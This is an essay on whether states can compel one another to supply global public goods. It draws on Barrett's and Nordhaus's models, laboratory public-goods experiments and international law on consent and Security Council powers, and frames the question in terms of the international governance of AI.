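# State sovereignty, coercion and global public goods: what they mean for the international governance of AI

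## The question, and what sovereignty, public goods and coercion mean here

Global public goods, such as a stable climate or the eradication of smallpox, benefit people in every country, whether or not their government helped to pay for them. Governments tend to supply too little of these goods because each would rather let the others pay. Within a country, the state usually solves this problem by forcing people to pay taxes, which fund public goods such as an army or a lighthouse. Nobody can tax states in this way, so many economists, lawyers and diplomats conclude that sovereign states can only supply global public goods voluntarily. Others think that states may compel one another to contribute, and that this doesn't require a world government. The disagreement now matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because any scheme of international oversight has to deal with states that refuse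 to cooperate. This would also be true of an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material.

States can tax and conscript people, and they prosecute those who evade taxes or conscription. In his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett argues that without those powers, free riding would leave even national defence unsupplied. The United Nations cannot tax, and although its members owe it dues, no state has to be a member. Barrett concludes that the supply of public goods between countries has to be voluntary.

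That "has to" could mean either that nobody is able to compel states or that nobody is entitled to. Barrett gives both reasons within a few pages, writing that no world government exists to enforce an agreement and that voluntary association is a hallmark of sovereignty. States could in principle solve the first problem by creating an enforcer, but if sovereignty rules out compulsion as such, that enforcer would be illegitimate even if it worked perfectly.

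### Global public goods and free riders

A global public good benefits people in all countries. It is non-excludable, meaning that no one can practically exclude a country from it, and non-rivalrous, meaning that one country's use leaves no less for the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry credits the modern statement of non-rivalry to Paul Samuelson in 1954 and of non-excludability to Richard Musgrave in 1959. The eradication of smallpox has both properties. Once the virus had stopped circulating, every country could stop vaccinating, including those that had paid nothing, and one country's safety did not reduce another's.

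Eradicating smallpox also brought benefits worth far more than it cost. Barrett's figures, which come from a 1988 history by Fenner and others, put international assistance at $98 million over about ten years and the benefit at about $1.35 billion a year. At a 3% discount rate, that is a return of 459 to one. The ratio seems to leave out what the countries with smallpox spent themselves, which was two-thirds of the cost of eliminating it within their borders. With that spending included, the return is still around 150 to one. Even so, the programme nearly failed. The World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), voted to make about a third of the international assistance compulsory. The rest was voluntary, and Barrett calls the donations miserly.

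A free rider is a state that enjoys a public good without contributing to it. Suppose two countries each value a project at 100, and it costs 150. If they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. If one pays alone, it loses 50 and the other gains 100. If neither pays, both get nothing. Each country does better by not paying, whether the other pays (100 instead of 25) or doesn't (0 instead of −50). So neither pays, and both miss out on the 25 they would have gained by splitting the bill. This is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which gives the same example with two people, notes that many economists take it as a justification for coercive government. John Stuart Mill had already made this argument for lighthouses in 1848, saying that the state has to raise a compulsory levy because passing ships can't be made to pay a toll.

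Whether a good is excludable depends on technology and law as well as on the good itself. Anyone with a receiver could once pick up a radio broadcast, but digital technology has made it possible to exclude listeners. A navy could keep foreign boats out of a high-seas fishery, but the International Task Force on Global Public Goods chapter points out that international law does not permit it. States can also tie a public good to something they can withhold, such as trade. One way to do this is to form a club, a group of states that share benefits among themselves and exclude or penalise outsiders.

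### How contributions combine

How much damage a refusal does depends on how the contributions add up.

The harm from greenhouse gases depends on total emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted, so a state that refuses to cut emissions reduces the collective effort by roughly its own share. A small state's refusal therefore makes little difference, but a large state's can make an agreement ineffective. Barrett expected the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, to make no material difference to greenhouse gas concentrations without the United States. Refusal can also do more harm than the state's share suggests, because industry shifts to countries without limits, an effect economists call leakage.

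Other goods are called "best shot" goods because only the largest contribution matters. An American charity, the March of Dimes, funded the research behind both polio vaccines, and the whole world uses them. A state gains almost no power by refusing to contribute to such a good, unless it is the only one able to provide it. If one country would gain more than the whole cost, it will probably pay by itself. If no single country's benefit covers the cost but their combined benefit does, they have to pool their money, as the backers of the particle physics laboratory CERN did, and one country's refusal can again do harm.

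The third possibility is that the smallest contribution sets the level for everybody. *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* borrows an example from the economist Jack Hirshleifer: people on an island build dykes against the sea, and the lowest dyke determines how well the whole island is protected. Any state, even a tiny or very poor one, can therefore veto a weakest-link good. Disease eradication is an example, because a virus is not eradicated as long as it survives in one country.

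Whether a weakest-link good requires coercion depends on what the holdout wants and what it can afford. When only one country still has smallpox, its choice decides whether the disease is gone for good. It has a strong reason to eliminate the disease, because it can then stop vaccinating forever. On Barrett's reading of the smallpox economics, coordination should have been enough, except that some poor countries lacked the money to do their part. Threats become relevant when the last country would still prefer not to act even though every other country has finished.

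Real cases are also less clear-cut than the dykes example. Barrett lists antibiotic resistance and defence against bioterrorism as weakest-link goods, but notes that countries can partly protect themselves from resistance with better public health and from bioterrorism with vaccine stockpiles. A lapse in one country still endangers others, but it doesn't reduce everyone's protection to that of the worst performer.

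### Three senses of sovereignty

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* entry gives the core meaning as supreme authority within a territory. A sovereign state is also independent of outside authority. Philpott, in *The Oxford Handbook of the History of Political Philosophy*, stresses that authority is a matter of right or legitimacy, not mere power. But people also use "sovereignty" to mean power, so it helps to distinguish three senses of the word.

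Sovereignty as a fact means that a state controls its territory and outsiders can't, in practice, make it do things. Sovereignty as a legal status means that other states recognise it as an equal and owe it non-interference, subject to any exceptions in international law. Sovereignty as a moral claim means that outsiders would wrong the state, or its people, by overriding its decisions.

When Iraq invaded and annexed Kuwait in 1990, Kuwait lost its sovereignty in fact but kept it in law. A coalition led by the United States went to war to restore Kuwait's sovereignty in fact, under a Security Council resolution allowing "all necessary means". Iraq was also sovereign in law, but this did not protect it from attack. Whether the coalition acted rightly is a moral question that neither the balance of forces nor the text of the resolution settles. Barrett counts the war as a case of states supplying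 a global public good by force, because it removed a regional threat, steadied the oil market and reinforced legal principles that most states rely on.

The claim that the supply of global public goods must be voluntary means different things depending on the sense of sovereignty. As a claim about power, it is true of some states and false of others, since a small, indebted country is much easier to coerce than a nuclear-armed one. As a claim about law, it depends on rules that states wrote and could rewrite. As a moral claim, it needs premises about why a state's independence deserves respect, and how much.

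### Coercion, and the disputed case of withheld benefits

Coercion means getting a state to act by threatening to make it worse off. Paying a state to cooperate is therefore not coercion, though payments often accompany threats.

Forms of coercion differ greatly in severity. In the mildest, a group of states stops providing something, such as aid or access to a technology. Trade penalties, which economists often call "trade sanctions", are more severe. For example, the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer, agreed to ban trade in ozone-depleting substances with countries that stayed out. Sanctions in the broader sense extend beyond the product in dispute to a country's finances and general commerce. The most severe form is force.

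Philosophers disagree about whether the mild end belongs on the scale at all, because the answer depends on what "worse off" is measured against. Robert Nozick, quoted in *Coercive Wage Offers*, held that a proposal is a threat if it makes the consequences worse than in the "normal and expected course of events". Harry Frankfurt disagreed. In his counterexample, as retold in the teaching handout *Coercion* (2026), a merchant raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he has only made them a poorer offer. Alan Wertheimer used a moral baseline instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, whether coercion is wrongful depends on a comparison with how well off the recipient ought to be.

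Suppose a group of countries has sold reactor fuel to a neighbour for twenty years and now says it will stop unless the neighbour lets inspectors in. This is a threat by Nozick's test, because the sales were normal and expected. On Frankfurt's view of the merchant, the sellers may merely be offering worse terms. On Wertheimer's view, whether this is a threat depends on whether the neighbour had a right to the fuel, which it might have if a treaty had promised the supply. If the group had never sold the neighbour anything, the same condition would be an offer by Nozick's test, although some philosophers think that offers can coerce too.

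Whether "join or lose access" is voluntary or coercive therefore depends on what the state had before and what others owed it. Advocates of clubs tend to call the arrangement voluntary and critics tend to call it blackmail, and both may be right, because they start from different baselines.

### The member in breach, the withdrawing state and the outsider

"Voluntary" also needs careful definition. In his 1999 article *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett finds two senses of the word in talk about treaties. One is that a state has no obligation to negotiate, sign or ratify a treaty. The other is that a state that has ratified a treaty, and is therefore obliged to follow it, may still get away with ignoring it because international enforcement is weak or absent. The first sense concerns law and the second power, and together they leave three different kinds of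 state that an enforcer might want to penalise.

A member in breach is a state that joined an agreement, accepted its penalties and then broke its rules. Russia came close to this when it threatened not to comply with the Montreal Protocol. The other parties threatened, mostly by implication, to restrict its trade, and Barrett reports that the threat worked.

A withdrawing state is one that joined a treaty and then lawfully leaves it, typically after giving notice, and its obligations end when the notice period does. This is a problem for any treaty that has penalties for breach but none for withdrawal, because a state facing a penalty can leave.

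An outsider never joined. The United States was one under the Kyoto Protocol, since it declined to ratify.

State consent, meaning a state's agreement to be bound by a rule or to submit to an institution, weakens from one case to the next. Penalising a member in breach enforces a commitment it made. A withdrawing state also made a commitment, but on terms that let it leave. An outsider made no commitment, so an argument based on broken promises doesn't apply to it.

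Unfortunately, the economics implies that coercion would do the most good where it is hardest to justify, against states that stay out of an agreement. Barrett reasons that the worst breach members need to deter is a member behaving exactly as it would if it had never joined. A credible penalty big enough to stop states from staying out will therefore also stop members from cheating, and he says compliance then comes "free-of-charge". But a penalty big enough to stop members from cheating may not be enough to stop states from staying out.

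A country that stays out of a treaty is not necessarily a free rider, because it may have little to gain from the good the treaty supplies. Barrett thinks sanctions are acceptable only against free riders. On his account, the Montreal Protocol helped make the threat of sanctions against developing countries fair by covering their costs of complying. A state can also free-ride inside a treaty, because full compliance with a weak treaty supplies very little of the good. When the SARS epidemic began, China kept the outbreak secret, and the disease spread around the world within weeks. The International Health Regulations bound China at the time, but they required reports of only plague, cholera and yellow fever, so China had no legal duty to report SARS.

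### What would count as a world state

The sociologist Max Weber defined a state by its successful claim to a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. A world state would hold that monopoly over the whole planet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) entry describes world government more loosely, as all humankind under one common political authority. Weber's definition is more useful here because it shows how much coercion can exist without a world state.

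The Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed in 1713 that the princes of Europe form an irrevocable alliance with a permanent congress to judge their disputes. If a member defied the congress, the others would coerce it by attacking together and sharing the cost. The scheme came close to Weber's monopoly on legitimate force because it took away the princes' right to make war, but it fell short because they would still have supplied the soldiers and governed their own subjects. Kant's federation, proposed in 1795, was much weaker. He gave it no state-like power, partly because he feared that a universal monarchy would end in despotism and then anarchy.

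The Montreal trade bans and the coalition in Kuwait are further from a world state than Saint-Pierre's alliance, since in both cases separate governments applied the pressure themselves. States can and do coerce one another without a world state. Whether that coercion is strong enough to get public goods supplied, and whether it is lawful or right, are separate questions that need different evidence. Economic models and experiments can show how contributions respond to penalties, though their assumptions may not fit real governments. Legal texts and rulings show what states may do to one another without consent, but deciding whether compulsion wrongs its target requires moral argument. The record of treaties and of bodies such as the IAEA can show whether governments carry out their threats and what happens when they do. AI raises further factual questions, including whether one country's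 lapse would endanger all the others and whether anyone could detect it.

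## What economic models and experiments show about voluntary and penalised supply

Economists have studied this problem mostly through environmental treaties. Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce such a treaty, so every state that joins must find it worth keeping. In Barrett's model, an agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) works through the model in detail and links this stability test to sovereignty as a legal status.

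### Ten states and a voluntary agreement

In a simple model, ten identical states can each supply one unit of a public good at a cost of 1. Each unit gives every state, including its supplier, a benefit of 0.3. A state acting alone would lose 0.7 (0.3 minus 1), so none supplies. If all ten supply, each gains 2 (3 minus 1).

Suppose that some of them form a group whose members decide together whether to supply. Three members would pay 1 each and get back 0.9, so a group of three does not supply. With four members, each nets 0.2. None of the four will leave, because the other three would then stop supplying and the leaver would get nothing. No fifth state will join, because it gets 1.2 for free as an outsider and would net only 0.5 as a member. The stable group therefore has four members. Each of the six outsiders gains six times as much as each member, and the ten states together net 8, compared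 with 20 if all of them supplied.

Every state would rather be one of the six, so it is hard to see why any would volunteer to be one of the four. The FAO paper notes this difficulty. It is less severe when some countries have more to gain than others, because those with the most to gain are the natural founders.

The size of the stable group depends on the payoffs. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) used a linear game of this kind to prove the economist Mancur Olson's conjecture that only a "small" number of states can sustain full cooperation, though that number can range from fewer than three states to at least 200, depending on the problem. Broad voluntary agreements are easiest to sustain when they achieve very little. If each unit in the example gave every state 0.11 instead of 0.3, all ten would join, because nine members could no longer break even without the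 tenth, but each would net just 0.1.

The result is similar when states choose how much to supply and each extra unit costs more than the last. In the FAO paper's example, ten countries share a pollution problem. With no agreement, each cuts 40 units of pollution and nets 3,800. The stable treaty has three signatories, which cut 120 units each and net 4,600, while the outsiders still cut 40 and net 6,200. An outsider that joined as the fourth signatory would net 5,600, so none joins. If all ten cooperated, each would cut 400 units and net 20,000. The treaty achieves about 12% of the gain from full cooperation.

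Harstad (2024), in *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, derives the same ceiling of three members and notes that some existing coalitions are much larger. Other assumptions about costs and benefits give other ceilings, so the figure of three shouldn't be taken literally. Under all the assumptions the FAO paper compares, a self-enforcing agreement does little to raise countries' welfare when there are many of them.

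But states deal with one another for decades, and this repetition might sustain the larger agreement. Each of the ten could promise to supply as long as all the others do, and threaten to stop for good if anyone cheats. In Harstad's version, a state that values next year's gains at a fraction δ of this year's will comply if the chance that others detect its cheating is at least 1/δ − 1. For a δ of 0.9, that is about 11%, which isn't very demanding.

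The others may not carry out the threat. If one of the ten stops supplying, the remaining nine still net 1.7 each by carrying on and get nothing by stopping, so they gain by forgiving the cheat. Barrett's repeated model allowed only punishments that countries would not be tempted to renegotiate, and treaties could do little in that model too. The FAO paper gives a formula for the largest number of countries that can sustain full cooperation in such a game.

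### A penalty that helps its target, and one that doesn't

Now suppose that every state that fails to supply faces a penalty. A state that holds back saves 1 but loses the 0.3 its own unit would have brought it, so it gains 0.7 whatever the others do. A penalty above 0.7 outweighs that gain, so all ten states supply, none is penalised, and each nets 2. That is more than any state got under the voluntary agreement, including the six free riders, who got 1.2 each.

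A coerced state could still complain that it would have got 2.7 by staying out while the other nine supplied. But without penalties the other nine would not all supply, because a voluntary group of that size breaks up. A state can therefore reasonably want the penalty to exist even though it would not supply without the threat of it.

If one state instead gains only 0.05 from each unit, an agreement under which all ten supply leaves it worse off than no cooperation. It receives 0.5 and gives up 1, ending at −0.5. Without any agreement it would have had 0, and if only the other nine had supplied it would have had 0.45. Forcing it to join therefore takes a penalty of more than 0.95.

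The reluctant state's unit is still worth producing, because it costs 1 and gives the other nine states 2.7 between them. The nine could pay the reluctant state 1 in total to produce it. That state would then net 0.5, slightly more than it gets by free riding, and each of the nine would net about 1.89, up from 1.70 without the tenth unit. The nine would still need penalties to hold one another to the agreement, but they wouldn't need to threaten the tenth state.

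Coercion that benefits the states being coerced solves a problem they share, and each of them could agree to it in advance. Coercing the tenth state without paying it raises the total but leaves that state worse off. The model shows that paying the state would avoid this loss, but not whether coercing it without payment would be right.

Payment is more complicated in practice than in the example. The nine would have to know that the tenth state gains only 0.05, and a state that gains 0.3 has a reason to understate its gain. Harstad points out that the prospect of being paid can lead countries to bargain harder, or to send negotiators who are reluctant to cooperate.

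### Nordhaus's climate club

The best-known attempt to put real-world numbers on penalties is *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus's (2015) presidential address to the American Economic Association. He begins with what he calls the "Westphalian dilemma". Sovereignty as a legal status, which he traces to the 1648 Treaty of Westphalia, means that a treaty binds only the countries that consent to it, so all agreements are "essentially voluntary". His solution leaves that status formally intact, since a country may still refuse to join his club, but the club's members will then impose a tariff on its exports.

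He first estimates how far carbon prices fall below the efficient level when each country considers only its own interests. A country that accounts for 10% of world output bears roughly 10% of the damage from its own emissions, so it has reason to set its carbon price at only 10% of the efficient level. The world's average price is then the efficient price multiplied by the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of all countries' shares of output. The index would be 10% for ten equal countries and is about 12% for actual national economies.

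In the club, members agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Most earlier proposals would have taxed imports according to the carbon emitted in making them, but Nordhaus finds that this does little to make countries join. The United States, for instance, exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates, so such a tax would barely affect emissions from its coal-fired power stations.

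His model divides the world into 15 regions, some of them single countries such as China and India. He tested four carbon prices, each with eleven tariff rates from 0% to 10%. For each combination, a computer repeatedly picked random sets of regions and switched them in or out of the club if the switch made them all better off, until it found no set whose members would all gain from switching. With no tariff, no region joined at any carbon price.

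| Carbon price per ton of CO₂ | Cut in emissions if all regions join | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All 15 regions at tariffs from about 2% |
| $25 | 18% | 9 regions at 1%, all 15 from about 2% |
| $50 | 36% | About 3 at 2%, with membership shifting; 13 at 6% |
| $100 | 72% | About 4 at 9%, with membership shifting; not all 15 even at 10% |

The bottom row shows a serious limitation. At a carbon price of $100, most regions prefer paying the tariff to joining the club, because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price while the harm from a given tariff stays the same. With so few members, the tariff covers little of world trade and hurts even less. At medium tariffs, aiming for $100 produces a lower average carbon price than aiming for $50. In the model, small penalties work only when the club requires modest cuts.

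In one of his examples, the United States decides whether to join a club of all the other high-income countries at a carbon price of $25. Without tariffs, joining costs it $8.2 billion a year compared with staying out. With a 4% tariff, joining leaves it $44.1 billion a year better off. Escaping tariffs on its own exports accounts for $15.6 billion of the difference between the two cases, and the tariffs it would charge countries still outside account for the other $36.7 billion. Most of the incentive here therefore comes from penalising non-members, and that gain disappears as they join.

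Nordhaus's results contain both kinds of coercion. At modest carbon prices and tariffs, every region does better than with no cooperation, even the regions that stay out and pay the tariff, because they still benefit from a cooler climate. But in 69 cases, or 12% of those with a tariff, a region ends up worse off than with no club. Most of these losses fall on South Africa and the region he calls Eurasia, whose economies emit a lot of carbon for what they produce. If a ton of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide, South Africa breaks even at a carbon price of about $18. A club with a $25 carbon price therefore puts it in roughly the position of the tenth state in the earlier example.

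Nordhaus's model doesn't let countries compensate one another, because he thinks such payments would destabilise the club. If three regions have 300 to share and a majority decides, an equal split gives each 100. But two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then win over one of them with a better offer, so a majority can overturn any division. Nordhaus does, however, suggest exempting the poorest countries until their incomes reach a threshold.

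He presents the exercise as an extended example, not a treaty proposal, and warns of a real danger to the world trading system. The model covers a single period and treats each region as one calculating actor. Its results for the two higher carbon prices change considerably with the assumed cost of cutting emissions. When he started the model from the membership of the Kyoto Protocol with no penalties, the coalition collapsed every time. This fits what happened, but it shows only that the model is consistent with the theory he built into it.

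### Who would punish, and what the target would do back

The ten-state example assumed that someone would impose the penalty. If imposing it harms the state that does so, each state would rather leave the job to the others, so punishing is itself a public good. Many sanctions do harm the states that impose them. Nordhaus gives the example of European sanctions on Russian energy companies, which would raise energy prices in Europe. He favours tariffs because a country that imposes a small one usually gains from it, mostly by pushing down the price it pays for imports.

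This holds only if the target doesn't respond with tariffs. Nordhaus assumes that countries will first amend trade law to allow the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, think that a promise not to retaliate is not credible. Countries keep their tariffs low because they expect others to do the same. A state facing a new tariff no longer has that reason to keep its own low, so its best response is to retaliate.

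In the model, if retaliation is forbidden, a club's tariffs can be strong enough that every state wants to join no matter what the others do. If retaliation is allowed, this is no longer possible. Either each state does best by free riding whatever the others do, or there are two stable outcomes, one with every state in the club and one with none. When there are two stable outcomes, every state is better off if all join, but a state gains by joining only if more than half of the others, at least, join too. A cautious government that thinks the others are as likely to stay out as to join will therefore stay out.

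Nordhaus's computer search stops when it finds a stable club. It doesn't test whether governments that start outside would end up joining. This seems to me a more damaging objection than any doubt about his cost estimates.

Iverson (2024), in *Tiered Climate Clubs*, proposes a design meant to avoid this problem. A few large economies form a first tier and set a carbon price for themselves. They also threaten other countries with tariffs, but demand only a fraction of their own price from them, set just low enough to avoid a trade war. Since the price in other countries rises with the first tier's, each increase the first tier makes also leads to more cuts abroad, which gives it a reason to set a higher price.

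In Iverson's model, the natural first tier is the United States and the European Union. They price carbon at 60% of the efficient level, and the rest of the world prices it at 43% of their price. Global emission cuts reach 32% of the efficient amount, compared with 7% if every country acts alone and 9% if the same two form an ordinary club that nobody else joins. These figures replace earlier ones that contained a calibration error. They depend on an assumption Iverson calls ad hoc, that the fraction a first tier can demand without provoking retaliation is proportional to its share of world output, so the model doesn't show that other countries would tolerate the demand.

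It may also be unable to punish its own largest members. Iverson cites a study by Böhringer and Rutherford that examined whether the EU and China could use trade sanctions to force the United States back into the Paris climate agreement, and concluded that the United States might be "too big to punish". If the first tier can't discipline its own members, global cuts fall from 32% of the efficient amount to 16%.

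Iverson expects critics to call the scheme "neocolonial bullying", since rich countries would be pressing poorer ones over a problem that the rich largely caused. He answers that somebody has to do the coercing and the strongest economies are best placed to do it, and that second-tier countries gain the most because they face lower carbon prices. His claim that coercion benefits the coerced countries is only as reliable as the model's estimates of what each country gains and pays.

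### What happens in the laboratory

The models assume that players look after themselves and calculate correctly. In experiments, people do neither reliably.

Fehr and Gächter (2002), in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, put 240 students into groups of four. Each student received 20 money units per round, and every unit a student contributed paid 0.4 units to each of the four. In half of the rounds, players could also spend money to fine one another, and each unit spent cost the target three. The experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round, so a punisher could never profit from a target's better behaviour later. More than four in five players punished at least once, although purely selfish players would never have done so. Contributions rose when players could punish and fell when they couldn't.

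This suggests that people will bear the cost of punishing more readily than the theory predicts. But the people they punish aren't always free riders. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a similar game in 16 cities. In some cities, players punished high contributors as much as low ones, and in some this was enough to cancel the benefit of allowing punishment. Punishing high contributors was more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation. Fines also use up money, which can offset the gains in a short game. Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008), in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment*, extended the game to 50 rounds and found that groups able to punish then earned more than groups that couldn't.

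In those games, the experimenters gave players the power to punish. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) let players decide whether to create that power themselves, which is closer to the position of states. Players chose whether to join an organisation, and those who joined then voted on whether to bring it into force. Once in force, it fined members who contributed too little but could not fine outsiders. Groups that set up an organisation cooperated more. But players mostly wanted an organisation that included everyone or none at all, and they often refused to set up a smaller one that would have left them better off, because outsiders could free-ride on it.

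That casts doubt on Barrett's prediction, which has the four suppliers in the ten-state example accepting 0.2 each while the other six collect 1.2. If governments resent free riders as much as these students did, even the small voluntary group may not form. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, tested coalition theory directly and confirmed its pessimistic predictions. Their groups did much better when the rules required every player to help negotiate a common minimum contribution, often coming close to the best possible result.

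### Linking trade to a public good

Barrett and Dannenberg tested the climate-club idea with retaliation allowed, using 600 students from two German universities in groups of five. Each player chose between handing in a red card, which contributed to the public good by giving every group member 2 tokens, and handing in a black card, which let the player keep 5 tokens. Players also earned tokens from trade with the other four, though the instructions did not call it trade. In the unlinked game, this trade continued regardless of which cards players chose. In the linked game, players traded only with those who had chosen the same colour, so free riders and contributors lost their trade with each other.

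Every group first played five rounds without linking, then voted four times on which game to play, playing five rounds after each vote. In some groups, one vote was enough to link, as when one country acts on its own. In others, linking took three or four of the five votes, and everyone who voted for it then had to contribute, as if a treaty had entered into force. Trade with each partner was worth either 3 tokens or 1. The table shows the last five rounds.

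| Who could link | Value of trade | Groups that linked | Players contributing in linked groups | Average payoff, linked and unlinked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one player | High | 80% | 94% | 21.7 and 17.9 |
| A majority, bound by its vote | High | 95% | 99% | 21.6 and 18.8 |
| Any one player | Low | 75% | 72% | 12.4 and 9.9 |
| A majority, bound by its vote | Low | 75% | 100% | 14.0 and 10.2 |

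Before anyone could link, between 40% and 46% of players contributed. Linking raised that share, but it was risky when trade was worth little and one player could impose the link. All 20 groups in that situation linked at the first opportunity, and fewer than half coordinated successfully. Their average payoff in those rounds was 10.8, down from 11.3 before they linked. Groups rarely recovered after coordination broke down. In 15 of 18 cases, they either kept failing or gave up on linking.

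Groups were slower to adopt the link under the treaty-like rule, which combined a majority vote with an obligation to contribute. Where trade was worth little, only 40% adopted it at the first vote, but when groups did adopt it, it worked almost every time. A majority vote without the obligation did no better than letting one player decide, so the commitment mattered. The published version, *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2022), also concludes that success took both a majority and a commitment by that majority to contribute. If states use tariffs as penalties, requiring a minimum number of members before any tariff applies protects early joiners from fighting a trade war alone.

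### From students to states

Players in this experiment earned roughly €10 to €22. A government deciding whether to close coal mines or start a trade war has jobs, elections and possibly its security at stake. People may punish out of anger when it costs them a few cents, but think harder when they could lose an industry. They may also act more rashly with small sums than a finance ministry would with large ones, so it isn't clear in which direction the results are misleading.

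The players were also equals, so no one in a group of five was too big to punish or gained as little from the public good as the tenth state. Barrett and Dannenberg name this symmetry as a limit of their model, along with the assumption that trade would have continued smoothly if it had not been linked to anything. Each student decided alone, whereas a treaty has to get past legislatures and lobbies. Harstad also stresses that the government that negotiates a treaty may not be the one that has to comply with it.

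The largest difference between the experiment and international politics may be that software carried out every penalty in the experiment. Once a group had linked, trade between contributors and free riders stopped automatically, and a player who had voted for a binding link couldn't hand in the black card. Governments have to decide to impose each tariff over the objections of their own exporters, and a state that has ratified a treaty can still break it.

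## What international law allows without a state's consent

A government that wants to put a tariff on a free rider first has to work out whether international law allows it. States can't impose a treaty on a country that refuses it, but the law often lets them penalize that country for refusing. A few kinds of rule bind even states that never agreed to them, and the UN Security Council can create new binding rules.

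### What counts as consent

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the rules for making and leaving treaties. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it without that state's consent. Governments guard this rule closely. Helfer's *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking* (2007) reports that governments objected loudly when UN officials suggested that certain treaties could automatically bind every state that neither voted against them nor opted out.

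Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids a treaty if a state obtained consent to it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter (FCDO, 1980). Force that the Charter permits does not void a treaty, and the article doesn't mention economic pressure. Nineteen states, mostly developing countries, proposed adding economic pressure at the conference that drafted the Convention. The conference instead adopted a separate declaration condemning it.

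As a result, the law accepts as consent much that looks like coercion. The European Union (EU) required Eastern European countries to ratify some treaties and renounce others before joining. Helfer doesn't count this as lawmaking without consent, because each country approved the changes through its own procedures. A harder case is the 1994 agreement on intellectual property, which developing countries had to accept to enter the World Trade Organization (WTO). Guzman (2012), in *Against Consent*, gives two readings of the agreement, and developing countries legally consented under both. They may have accepted stronger patents in exchange for better access to rich countries' markets. Or, since the WTO was replacing the old trading system, rich countries may have removed the option of keeping the existing terms, leaving developing countries to choose between the patents and exclusion from world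 trade.

Consent protects a state from new obligations, but it also has a limit: it doesn't protect the state from the effects of agreements between other states. Guzman's example is OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. All its members have consented to its practices, but importing countries pay the resulting higher prices.

### Custom and peremptory norms

Customary law arises when states generally follow a practice and believe that the law requires it. It binds all states except a persistent objector, which must object publicly, consistently and before the rule becomes established. Guzman disagrees with lawyers who conclude from this exception that any state that kept quiet must have agreed. A government may keep quiet for diplomatic reasons or because the rule hardly affects it, and a state that gains independence after a rule is established never had the chance to object. He also does not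 accept that states consented to the process by which custom forms, since a few European states developed that process and no state can opt out of it.

States sometimes deliberately use customary law to affect states outside a treaty. In *Collective Decision-Making in International Governance*, Meyer (2014) describes a clause in the United States' model investment treaty in which both parties affirm that the treaty's rules on expropriation are already customary law. Because the treaty already binds both parties, the clause mainly affects other states.

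A peremptory norm binds states whether or not they consent. It allows no exceptions, and any treaty that conflicts with it is void. The usual list includes the bans on slavery, genocide, torture and aggressive force, though lawyers dispute some entries. There is no accepted procedure for creating such a norm, so states that wanted to force a holdout to cut its emissions or regulate a new technology couldn't simply write one and apply it.

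### The Security Council as legislator

The Security Council can act much faster. In Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, members agree to carry out its decisions. If the Council determines under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, it can order economic and diplomatic sanctions under Article 41 or, if it considers these inadequate, turn to military action under Article 42. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, but it exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which contains these powers. A state's legal sovereignty is therefore no defence against such measures once the Council has found a threat to the peace.

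UN members agreed in Article 25 of the Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions, so one could say they consented even to these. Helfer replies that a state is more likely to disobey a new duty it never accepted, even if it once endorsed the process that created it. Leaving the UN is not a realistic way to avoid such a duty, and lawyers haven't settled whether members may leave.

The Council has used these powers cautiously. Guzman cites a count of 477 resolutions adopted under Chapter VII by the late 2000s, only 21 of them during the Cold War. Almost all dealt with a particular conflict or country, such as Iran or North Korea over their nuclear programmes, and most of the targets were small, weak or unpopular. The Council can authorise force but has no army, so it depends on states willing to fight.

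The UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September. It required every UN member to criminalise the financing of terrorism, deny terrorists safe haven and freeze their assets. Its core provisions came from a treaty that only four states had ratified and that was not yet in force. Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, obliges every member to prevent terrorist groups from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. It is the closest precedent for a worldwide legal duty to keep a dangerous technology out of private hands.

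Critics objected that fifteen governments had legislated for the whole world. Andrea Bianchi, whom Helfer quotes, wrote that the Council had acted "as a world government, rather than as peace enforcer". Each government still did its own policing, however, so this was far from a world state in Weber's sense. Other critics objected that a powerful country was imposing its own laws, and American officials did present Resolution 1373 as a way to export US counterterrorism legislation.

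Lawyers also disagree about whether the Security Council can use powers designed for specific crises to make general rules. Eric Rosand, whom Helfer cites, finds nothing in the Charter to prevent this. Guzman thinks there must be limits, and says a resolution governing international banking services would "strain credibility". Yet Resolution 1373 already requires every country to act on certain bank accounts. The link to security seems to be what matters, and the Council itself decides whether that link exists.

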